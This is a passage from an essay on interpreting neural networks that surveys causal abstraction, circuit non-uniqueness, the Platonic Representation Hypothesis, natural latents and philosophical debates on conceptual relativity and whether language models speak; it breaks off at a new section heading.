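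The theorem does not apply when only linear maps are allowed, and the scores of linear maps on the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training. But some small networks have been shown to store information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. A researcher who allows only linear maps may therefore reject a correct explanation, but allowing any map makes it possible to accept every explanation. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

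### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers have worried for decades that it is too easy to say that something carries out a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple machine that moves among a fixed set of states). In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle suggested that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar.

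Suppose a machine goes through the states red, green and red. A rock's atoms are always moving, so over the same period the rock goes through three physical states, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. If we define "red" as *p*₁ or *p*₃ and "green" as *p*₂, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine. These definitions are much like Newman's made-up relation, because we chose them after seeing what they had to match.

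The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the rock has to match everything the machine's rules specify, including what the machine would have done from other states or with other inputs, and not just one sequence of states. He added that the states of a complex computation have several components. Each component has to correspond to its own part of the object, and those parts have to affect one another as the computation requires. Labeling the states a rock happened to go through doesn't meet these requirements.

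Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of this kind, because its maps also correctly predict the results of interventions. Chalmers's causal requirements therefore don't rule out these maps. But the theorem doesn't show that Searle's wall runs WordStar, because the wall has no outputs that solve WordStar's tasks. The theorem assumes a network that already gives the right answers, and shows only that a perfect score under an unrestricted map can't show how the network gets them.

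### Limiting the maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map connecting the two is extremely contorted. Such a map would, in principle, let someone control the network by thinking in terms of the algorithm. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains what the network does, because a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do in new situations.

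They illustrate this with the same task of comparing two pairs. A natural algorithm checks whether the items in each pair match, then compares the results. Another system could check the first pair but work out the final answer directly from all four items, without checking the second pair separately. If we know its result for the first pair and its final answer, we can deduce whether the second pair match. We can therefore use a map to find a "second pair match" variable in this system, even though no part of it computes one.

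Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes in the first pair and faces in the second. If she checks each pair, she should be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces as soon as she can tell up from down. If she has only learned which combinations of shapes and faces get a "yes", she may have to start again. Her answers about arrows can distinguish these possibilities, which a map that scores perfectly on shapes and faces can't do.

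Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that linear maps can support predictions about a network's answers to new inputs. Huang and colleagues found that locating an algorithm's variables with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Geiger and colleagues also leave open that different systems and tasks may need different restrictions on the maps. If so, a researcher's goal affects which maps she should allow, but whether a map predicts the network's answers to new inputs is still a matter of fact.

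Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

A linear map can nevertheless make it look as though gender controls the verb. Suppose the extra neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and a separate activation makes the verb plural when it is above zero. This activation is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so the model outputs "is". Now suppose the map combines the two numbers into one variable, their sum, which is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. To give the man's sentence the woman's sum, the swap must add 2 in total, and it adds 1 to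 each number. This raises the verb activation to 0.5, so the model outputs "are".

Running the unaltered model normally would expose this mistake, because it writes "is" for both subjects. A false explanation that also predicts the model's normal outputs would be harder to catch. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar spurious features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the swaps is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but not sufficient.

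### Comparing with untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a test against chance. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. With the standard methods of the time, they found regions of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested so many regions that some were bound to match by chance.

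An equivalent test in AI runs the same analysis on copies of the network with randomized parameters. If *k* of *n* copies score at least as well as the trained network, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *n*), and a small value means a randomized network would rarely score as well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 20 untrained Pythia models all scored 100% with a non-linear map, the *p*-value would be 1, however well the trained model did.

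Comparing a trained network with randomized copies can change what a probe's success means. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than on 100 randomized copies. The results for geography were more favourable to the trained network. On Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of places, the input vectors of a small Pythia model already predicted coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after the vectors passed through randomized layers and rose slightly after they passed through the trained ones.

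But a comparison with randomized copies probably wouldn't catch the false gender feature, because that feature relies on an activation that reliably makes verbs plural, and an untrained model is unlikely to have one.

The paper also shows that better interventions can reduce the number of explanations. In its example, two neurons each copy an input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so each neuron looks like a complete explanation of it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if a researcher sets one neuron to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which an explanation that includes only the other neuron doesn't predict. After she tests both neurons this way, only the explanation that includes both is left.

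The same approach works for the five-neuron XOR network. If an account must predict the effect of changing any neuron, the OR–NAND algorithm and the one-sided algorithm are both insufficient, but a description of both layers is enough. But that description is close to a wiring diagram, and nobody could understand a wiring diagram of a network with billions of parameters. Researchers also don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between explanations of a large network.

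### Language models in 2026

The XOR networks could be a special case, since they are tiny and perform a very simple task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for the same problem in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and concluded that it occurs there too.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for circuits that shared as few connections as possible. The circuits' task was again to work out who receives something in a sentence. The researchers found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, each about 4% of the model's total, with only 96 connections in common. Either could do the task perfectly with every other connection switched off. The researchers went on to find 20 good circuits, and the number of connections common to all of them fell as they found more. They also found a circuit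 with just three connections, none of which was indispensable, because for each one they could find another good circuit without it.

These circuits aren't simply spare copies of each other. When Chen and colleagues switched off only the smaller circuit, the model's accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than choosing between the two names at random, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections were still on. The larger circuit could do the task alone, but most of it couldn't do the task with the rest of the model running. So its perfect score shows what part of GPT-2 can do in isolation, which may differ from what it normally does.

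Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define tasks and circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task can work poorly on another. People may group together examples that a model handles quite differently. If so, searching for one circuit per task will give confusing results.

The size of a circuit's components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Circuits built from large components were similar both across examples of the same task and across different tasks, while circuits built from individual neurons differed in both cases. An auditor may therefore be unable to find a single circuit that shows what is distinctive about a task and also holds for most examples of it.

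There is some evidence of regularity. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers keep finding similar circuits in different models, including one type that continues repeated patterns in text. Many circuits could still pass the tests in each model, however. None of these studies examined a model near the current frontier, so we don't know how far the problem extends there.

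### Can we live with several explanations?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation of a network if our existing explanations let us predict and control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

The comparison with mechanics is reassuring only if the explanations of a network also make the same predictions. Mathematicians have proved that the two versions of mechanics agree across a wide range of cases. But two explanations of a language model may have agreed only on the few thousand sentences tested, and could disagree on the next one. An auditor who has several explanations should therefore look for inputs or interventions on which they disagree. If she can't find any, she should report all the explanations,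 not just the first one she found.

Sometimes the explanations answer different questions. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if a neuron in the second layer of the five-neuron network fails needs the one-sided algorithm, which correctly predicts that losing "only *A*" will make the network give the wrong output for (1, 0). Her colleague, who is worried about the NAND neuron in the first layer, needs the OR–NAND algorithm. But neither of them can correctly call the "only *A*" neuron a NAND neuron. If it were one, giving it the value it has on (0, 0) while the network runs on (1, 1) would change the output to 1, but the output stays at 0.

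## Do separately trained systems converge on one representation of the world?

The results of causal tests on one network can fit several explanations, but a monist can also compare networks with each other. Suppose separately built networks, with different designs and training data, all develop the same internal map of the world. The best explanation might be that there is only one good map, and that each state means whatever its position on the map stands for, regardless of who reads it. This is the main empirical argument for monism, and it works only if the networks do converge and we can infer what their states mean from that convergence.

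### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Early evidence came from image-recognition networks. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple trainable map. The combination still worked well, even when one network had been trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones.

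In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an idea known as universality. They had found detectors for edges and curves in several image networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. These detectors are an easy case for universality, because edges and curves efficiently describe almost any photograph. Two networks can share these detectors and still sort animals or buildings quite differently.

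Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, hypothesizing that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and a written description of a scene are both partial records of it. On this view, a network that learns enough from either kind of record should recover the structure of the world that produced both. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects on a wall.

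Huh and colleagues proposed several causes of convergence. Each additional task rules out some of the representations that were good enough for the earlier tasks. A larger network can form more kinds of representation, so it is more likely to reach the best one, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which might narrow the choice further. The first cause fits the XOR experiments, where networks trained on several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations. But ruling out some representations does not mean that only one will remain, and the second cause presupposes a single best representation.

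Their own evidence came from two comparisons. First, they examined 78 vision models, which turn pictures into vectors. The models that did best on a range of other visual tasks represented pictures of places more similarly to one another than the weak models did. For the second comparison, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared how the two kinds of model arranged them. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Those models are now several generations old, and much of the later argument has been about how to measure the resemblance.

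### Two ways to measure agreement

Suppose a vision model sees pictures of six things and a language model reads their names. Real models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these two invented models give each thing a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | van | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Language model | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

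Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how often two models place the same items close together. For each item, we list its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and find the share that appears on both lists. The score is the average of these shares. In both models, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the car and the van, and the rose and the tulip. With *k* = 1, the overlap is therefore 1, the highest possible score.

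Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how closely two models agree on the similarities between all pairs of items. It compares each model's table of similarities after adjusting both tables so that only departures from the average count. When each item has a single number, as here, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows. It is about 0.25 because the vision model puts vehicles between animals and flowers, while the language model puts flowers between animals and vehicles.

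We need to compare both scores with what chance would produce. If we shuffled the language model's numbers among the six things at random, both scores would average 0.2. The overlap is far above 0.2, but the CKA is barely above it.

### Does the agreement beat chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that chance agreement can grow with model size. Larger models use longer vectors, and for a fixed number of items, longer vectors raise the CKA score even between unrelated representations. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 chances of a high score, while two 40-layer models give 1,600. Either effect could make larger models look more alike when they aren't.

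To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and, for each shuffle, found the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then took the level *t* that only about 5% of these highest scores exceeded. If the real score *s* is above *t*, the calibrated score is (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), and otherwise it is 0. For example, if *s* is 0.4 and *t* is 0.3, the calibrated score is about 0.14.

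They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They present it as a refinement, since two models that agreed on the whole pattern would also agree on neighbours.

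In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had mixed up two differences between the measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole pattern and depends on exact similarities. Either difference might explain why the trend disappeared under CKA. They therefore added a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, which links all the items with the smallest possible total length, and then it counts the links that the two models' trees share.

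In the example, each tree has five links. Both trees join cat to dog, car to van and rose to tulip. The vision model's tree also joins dog to car and van to rose, while the language model's joins dog to rose and tulip to car. Three of the five links match, so the overlap is 0.6.

With real models, spanning-tree overlap stayed above chance for all 204 pairs after calibration, and it generally rose with model size. You et al. then reduced the weight of a shared link if its length differed between the two models. At one setting, a link 10% longer in one model counts for 39% of a perfect match, and at a setting ten times stricter it counts for less than 0.01%. Stricter settings were bound to lower the scores. More importantly, they also weakened the rise with model size, both for neighbours and for spanning trees. You et al. concluded that models converge much more on which items are connected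 (structure) than on how far apart the items are (geometry).

### How fine is the agreement?

A set of 1,024 pictures is sparse. If it contains only a few cars, they will be each other's nearest neighbours in both models because the set has nothing closer. In a larger set, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same type of car in the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore enlarges the set to 15 million.

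On the original set, a vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours. On a set of 15 million items, they shared 0.08, which is still far above chance. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models shared between 3.5 and 6.2 of ten on the larger sets. When the comparison used the nearest 1% of the set instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap between vision and language models stayed roughly constant as the set grew. Vision and language models seem to have similar broad categories but to arrange the items within a category differently.

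The captions might leave out what the pictures show, so Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose until captions reached 100 to 250 words, but remained well below the agreement between two vision models. They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not follow the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. The trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

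They compare the two kinds of model to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a species perceives it. A tick and a bat can live in the same wood but perceive different worlds, because the tick senses warmth and the bat hears echoes.

### Does calibration remove too much?

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) re-examined all these results in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the fall Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues would agree that their larger sets test finer distinctions, so the disagreement is mostly about whether models must share those distinctions to count as converging.

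Shi and colleagues also point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. All three shared links in the example are of this kind, as were about 88% of the links shared by real vision and language models. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but the number shared had no clear trend with model size. The spanning trees therefore mostly repeat the evidence from nearest neighbours and are weak evidence of shared global structure.

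The criticism of the calibration matters most for the Platonic hypothesis. The CKA score expected by chance differs between layers, and is highest where activations vary in many independent directions. When the calibration takes the highest score over all layers, the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers with the highest real scores.

Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and its chance level is 0.10, giving a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model's best score is 0.36, but a different layer raises its chance level to 0.25, giving a calibrated score of 0.15. Calibration reverses their ranking, even if the layer that produced the larger model's best score had little chance agreement.

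Shi and colleagues found that this can happen in real families of language models. They measured the trend as a correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the comparison instead used a fixed layer, the middle or last one in each model, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families.

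This makes global convergence an open question again. The evidence includes only three model sizes each from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't. Even the nearest-neighbour results can depend on how activations are processed. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, omitting a step that limits extreme activations changed the trend for nearest-neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

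More data may not remove every difference between models. If we double one of a network's activations and halve the weights applied to it, the outputs stay the same but the distances between its internal states change. Shi and colleagues proved that in a simple network that compresses and reconstructs its input, the random starting point can create permanent differences of this kind. In their experiment, none of the 48 pairs of training runs ended with matching distances, however many examples the runs used. When they added weight decay, a common training rule that penalizes large weights, the distances matched once the runs had enough data. The data came from the same source in both cases, so weight decay caused the change. Larger image networks only partly followed the theory.

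### When can two agents translate each other's concepts?

These experiments measure how similar particular models are. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead use mathematics to ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's.

A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes. Suppose Alice observes two postcards from the same print run, with unrelated messages on the back, and her latent is the printed design. It meets two conditions:

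- **Mediation:** once she knows the design, neither card tells her anything more about the other. If the cards are *X*₁ and *X*₂ and the design is Λ, then *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** she can work out the design from either card alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural". Suppose Bob makes the same predictions about the cards but explains them with a different latent, the design plus the message on the first card. His latent also satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because anyone who knows his can work out hers. The reverse isn't true, because hers leaves out the message.

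The theorem guarantees that a natural latent is a function of any other latent that satisfies mediation. Everything the two cards have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so that latent must contain the design they share. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

Only natural latents guarantee a translation. Bob could use the whole first card or the whole second card as his latent, since either one trivially accounts for what the cards share. To be sure of a translation in both cases, Alice needs a latent that she can recover from either card alone.

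Exact natural latents are uncommon, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows small errors. In one of their examples, a container holds gas at a steady temperature, and that temperature is an approximate natural latent. Any fairly large portion of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in distant portions are nearly independent.

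The guarantee has demanding assumptions. The agents must make the same predictions about the observations and divide them into the same parts, and each agent's latent must account for everything the parts have in common. A natural latent must also exist. Two sisters' heights are related through their genes and childhood diet, but these don't form a natural latent because they can't be inferred from either height alone.

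Wentworth's broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the world is full of useful summaries like temperature and that very different minds will come to use them. He and Lorell give informal reasons to expect this. A system with limited capacity for passing on information will tend to keep only what it needs for prediction, and a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track what many inputs reveal. But the theorem doesn't establish how often natural latents exist or whether systems will learn them in training.

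It also doesn't determine what an agent observes. If two cyclists ride to the same town, their odometers will give nearly the same reading, and road distance is an approximate natural latent for the two readings. For two engineers timing a radio signal between the same places, the natural latent is straight-line distance. Both latents are objective, but which one an agent finds depends on what it has to predict.

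### What would convergence prove?

Even if future experiments settled the dispute over measurement in favour of global convergence, the models might agree only because they learned from the same sources. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a hundred language models trained before the move would all still name Warsaw, and the hundredth would add almost nothing to the evidence from the first. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement they found is what we should expect from overlapping internet data.

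Pictures and captions are not fully independent sources, because people choose both. They photograph dogs far more often than soil bacteria, and they write captions about what they notice. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain how similar two representations look, because a representation also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. It adds that researchers have no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) makes the narrower, more easily defended prediction that capable models of *the same environment* will converge. It reports some support from networks that learn to predict an environment, with limits that depend on the networks' design.

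A defender of convergence can reply that broader data should remove the human bias. People's photographic habits will influence a model less if it also learns from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. Critics answer that people also designed these instruments and pointed them at things they found interesting. That makes the data selective, but not wrong. A lake wider than a pixel will appear in a satellite image whatever the designers hoped to see. But selective data can still lead every model to the same partial picture, and the models' agreement won't show what is missing. Agreement between a language model and a network trained only on seismometer readings would be much better evidence than agreement between two models trained on the internet.

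Critics also argue from physics that there may be no single description for models to converge on. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and these theories don't always fit together neatly. Water boils at a definite temperature, but the statistical theory of its molecules gives a sharp transition only for an infinite number of them. To define entropy in terms of molecules, physicists also have to choose which differences in their arrangement to ignore. Models trained on data from different scales might therefore learn different concepts, each useful at its own scale, and training on more data might not bring those concepts together.

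This argument doesn't show that the descriptions contradict each other, or that anyone can choose which variables work at a given scale. Temperature is approximately natural for large portions of gas but not for single molecules, because the speed of one molecule reveals little about the temperature. An agent that observes large portions should therefore find temperature useful, whatever its designers wanted, but one that follows three molecules may not. A monist could say that the one true representation covers every scale, but agreement among models that all learned at the human scale would be poor evidence for it.

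*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without some criterion for what fixes a state's content, the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation. Calibration partly addresses this worry, because shuffled captions rarely produce as much agreement on neighbours as real ones. But even a correlation that isn't due to chance can fail to settle what a state represents. If matching the world doesn't determine what a model's states are about, matching another model doesn't either.

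If ten companies each trained a cycling-time assistant on rides in open country, and the distance states of all ten matched perfectly, all ten might still wrongly predict the same five-minute ride across the estuary. A researcher would learn more about what the states represent by testing one assistant there than by adding an eleventh to the comparison.

States can also represent the same thing without matching. One assistant might store road distance in kilometres and another its logarithm. The first would put towns 10 km and 20 km away much closer together than towns 100 km and 200 km away, while the second would put both pairs equally far apart. Their geometries would differ, but tests at the estuary could still show that both assistants track the length of the road. A failure to converge therefore wouldn't refute monism, since each state could have exactly one correct interpretation even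 if no two models arranged their states alike.

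## If goals select the interpretation, does truth become relative?

If one assistant stores road distances in kilometres and another stores their logarithms, the two records don't conflict, because each can be converted into the other. Some philosophers think correct descriptions can differ more deeply, so that two people can describe the same situation in ways that seem to contradict each other and both be right. If so, someone who picks a description to suit her goals might also be picking what is true.

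### Three objects or seven?

Putnam's main example, which he used repeatedly from 1987, is a world of just three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*. The obvious count is three objects, which Putnam associated with Carnap. Some Polish logicians held that any two things make up a further thing, their sum, as a blade and a handle make up a knife. For them the world also contains *a*+*b*, *a*+*c*, *b*+*c* and *a*+*b*+*c*, so it has seven objects. This second count comes from mereology, a theory of parts and wholes that Stanisław Leśniewski developed in the 1910s.

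Suppose *a* is red all over and *b* is black all over. "There is an object that is partly red and partly black" is false on Carnap's count but true on the Polish logician's, which includes the sum *a*+*b* as an object. Putnam concluded that nothing about the world requires us to talk in either way, and that it is senseless to ask whether sums really exist. He called this conceptual relativity. But he thought that once we have decided how to use the word "object", we must answer three on Carnap's count or seven on the Polish logician's, "because that is how many there are", and that five would be wrong on either.

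Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, argues that the two counts conflict, and that Putnam confused languages with theories. To get from three objects to seven, the Polish logician has to add a postulate that any two objects have a sum. Someone can deny this postulate while using all the logician's vocabulary, including the word "part", so the two really disagree. Raatikainen also thinks the postulate is doubtful, since science seems to get by without it.

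He is right that adding a word to a language doesn't add four objects to the world. But his argument works only if both sides use "object" in the same sense, and Putnam wrote of objects "in the Polish logician's sense". If the senses differ, we can translate between them. Wherever the logician says "object", Carnap can say "one or more individuals". The sentence about red and black then means that there are some individuals, at least one of them red and at least one black, and Carnap agrees. The logician can in turn translate Carnap's "object" as "object with no smaller parts".

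Similarly, a shop that stocks one table, one lamp and one rug could list seven products if it sells them separately and in every combination. The person packing the van counts three items, while the person printing price labels counts seven products. They are answering different questions, and either can check the other's count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong relativism, in which the same judgment can be true in one framework and false in another, from weak relativism, in which a truth in one framework may be impossible to express in another. If we can translate between the frameworks, Putnam's example doesn't support strong relativism, because the sentence that changes truth value expresses a different judgment in each. The example could support weak relativism if Carnap's language could talk about individuals only one at a time and had no word for "part",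 because he then couldn't state what the logician had said.

### Goodman's many worlds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman went further in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978). "The sun always moves" and "The sun never moves" contradict each other, yet both are right in suitable frames of reference. The usual solution is to mention the frame, as in "The sun moves relative to the earth". Goodman objected that this tells us only what holds under a given description, and he asked what anyone could say about the world apart from all descriptions. He preferred to say that conflicting right descriptions, or "versions", are true of different worlds, and he thought people make these worlds by making versions.

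Goodman thought that a great many versions were wrong, including any that were inconsistent. But he counted works of art among the right ones, which the philosopher W. V. Quine thought was going too far. According to Quentin Kammer's account of their debate, Quine allowed that incompatible physical theories might both be correct versions of the world, but regarded talk of versions outside physics as a weak metaphor. For Quine, a version had to cover everything that happens, down to the flicker of a thought, and only physics is meant to do that.

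If each description has its own world, it is hard to explain why different descriptions agree so well. Suppose a suitcase lies on a rack in a train travelling at 100 km/h. A passenger describes the suitcase as at rest, and someone on the platform describes it as moving at 100 km/h. If the train hits an obstacle and stops dead, both calculate that the suitcase flies towards the front of the carriage at about 100 km/h relative to the rack. Their agreement is easy to explain if they are describing one suitcase in one world.

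Goodman could reply that the flying suitcase also belongs to a version, but it belongs to both versions. His question about what the world is like apart from all descriptions has no answer, because any answer would be a description, but it doesn't follow that there is more than one world.

### Could a language be untranslatable?

In *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, Davidson (1973) attacked an assumption behind many kinds of relativism, that different conceptual schemes organize the same neutral material differently. He identified schemes with languages and held that languages share a scheme if they can be translated into each other, so two schemes differ only if translation between them fails.

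Davidson first considered a complete failure of translation. He asked what would show that a stranger's sounds were a language if we couldn't translate any of them. Saying that the language organizes reality doesn't answer this. Someone can organize a closet only by arranging the separate things in it, such as shirts and shoes, and if a language dealt with the same things as ours, we should be able to translate its words for them. Saying that its sentences fit the evidence doesn't answer it either. Davidson took this to mean only that they are true, and he thought we couldn't understand truth in a language without any idea of how to translate it.

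Partial failure is more common. Davidson imagined a friend who sees a ketch sail by and calls it a "handsome yawl". A yawl is a similar two-masted boat with one mast in a different position. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We can decide between these explanations only by assuming that he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat in front of him. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. If we supposed instead that nearly all his beliefs were false, we could not work out what any of his words meant.

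Davidson added that if we can't make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we can't make sense of everyone sharing one either, so his argument doesn't support monism.

The argument about complete failure is the weaker part. Scholars have good reason to think that Linear A records a language, although they can't translate it. Davidson could answer that someone with more evidence could translate it, but it is less clear that humans could translate the language of much more intelligent beings. Thomas Nagel made this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that the world contained nothing they couldn't understand.

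Putnam instead replied that the same person can learn to count both as Carnap did and as the Polish logician did, and can translate between the two, so conceptual relativity never depended on an untranslatable language. Davidson's argument therefore challenges the idea of conceptual schemes that can't be translated into each other, but not the claim that three and seven can both be correct counts.

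### Do language models have a world of their own?

In 2024 the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi proposed that a language model builds a coherent "world within" from the relations among its vectors. She held that it represents *a* world and not *the* world, because it can't sense anything outside itself. Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson's argument to dispute this. When people call a model's statement a hallucination, they mean that it is false or made up. To recognize "Vienna is the capital of Armenia" as a mistake, we have to take "Vienna" and "Armenia" as names for the places we call by those names. Denson concludes that the model's words belong to our world, even though the model has no beliefs.

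Fazi replied in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that the mistake exists only for the human reader. She argues that, for the model, an output is true insofar as it coheres with the model's own representations. Since people and models exchange tokens without necessarily sharing meanings, she counts three worlds: the human one, the machine's and one they share. She denies that this is relativism and compares her view to the later work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who thought that groups of terms in different theories could lack a common measure without making communication impossible.

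If Fazi means that the same claim about Armenia is false for us and true for the model, her view is strong relativism, even if she rejects the label. She would do better to call the output coherent without calling it true. If Poland moved its capital, a model that still answered "Warsaw" could be coherent, but its answer would be wrong. Without the claim about truth, her proposal is about what the model's states represent, and it could be correct without making any false answer true.

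Denson's argument doesn't rule that proposal out, because the argument concerns outputs that people read as language. Denson accepts that nobody can translate between vectors and sentences, but says this isn't a failure of translation because the vectors aren't a language. If so, an argument about languages can't show what the vectors are about. Interventions are more useful for that. With Othello-GPT, for example, researchers could match internal states with the board and predict how editing those states would change the model's moves.

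### Does a language model speak?

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything. On Paul Grice's theory, a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends her audience to respond in a certain way partly because they recognize that intention. Models have no such intentions, so on this theory they don't speak. Pragmatists look at what people can do with the sentence, such as inferring that Paris is in France, rejecting Lyon as the capital, or challenging the model and getting a correction. On this view, the model takes part in language.

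Leighton thinks we don't need one theory for every purpose, and should ask in what sense a model speaks and why we want to know. The answer is then relative to a framework, but this is as harmless as it is for the number of objects in Putnam's example. If "speaks" requires the kind of intentions Grice described, users can't make a model speak by wanting it to, however helpful they find it.

The riskier part of the paper concerns what makes a sentence about the world. Leighton gives the job to people's practices of using and correcting sentences. If that were all, a community could make any string be about anything just by treating it that way. Leighton therefore adds three conditions:

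- **Public answerability:** other people can challenge a claim and ask for reasons. If someone says that a train leaves at 3 p.m., anyone can consult the timetable.
- **Error-sensitivity:** people must withdraw or correct the claim when it turns out to be wrong.
- **World-involving defeaters:** observations, instrument readings and failed plans can all count against the claim.

The third condition does the most to prevent "anything goes". A sect that checked every statement against a sacred book could argue vigorously and correct itself often, but it would fail this condition if it ignored a train leaving in front of it.

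Leighton goes too far in explaining misrepresentation itself as the loss of entitlement to a claim. Suppose everyone relies on a careful survey that gives the distance to a town as 12 km, but the road is 13 km long and nobody ever measures it again. People remain entitled to say "12 km", but they are wrong. Leighton could reply that they would lose their entitlement if someone measured the road. That is true, but they would lose it because the road is 13 km long, and it was that long before anyone measured it.

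### Content as the best interpretation

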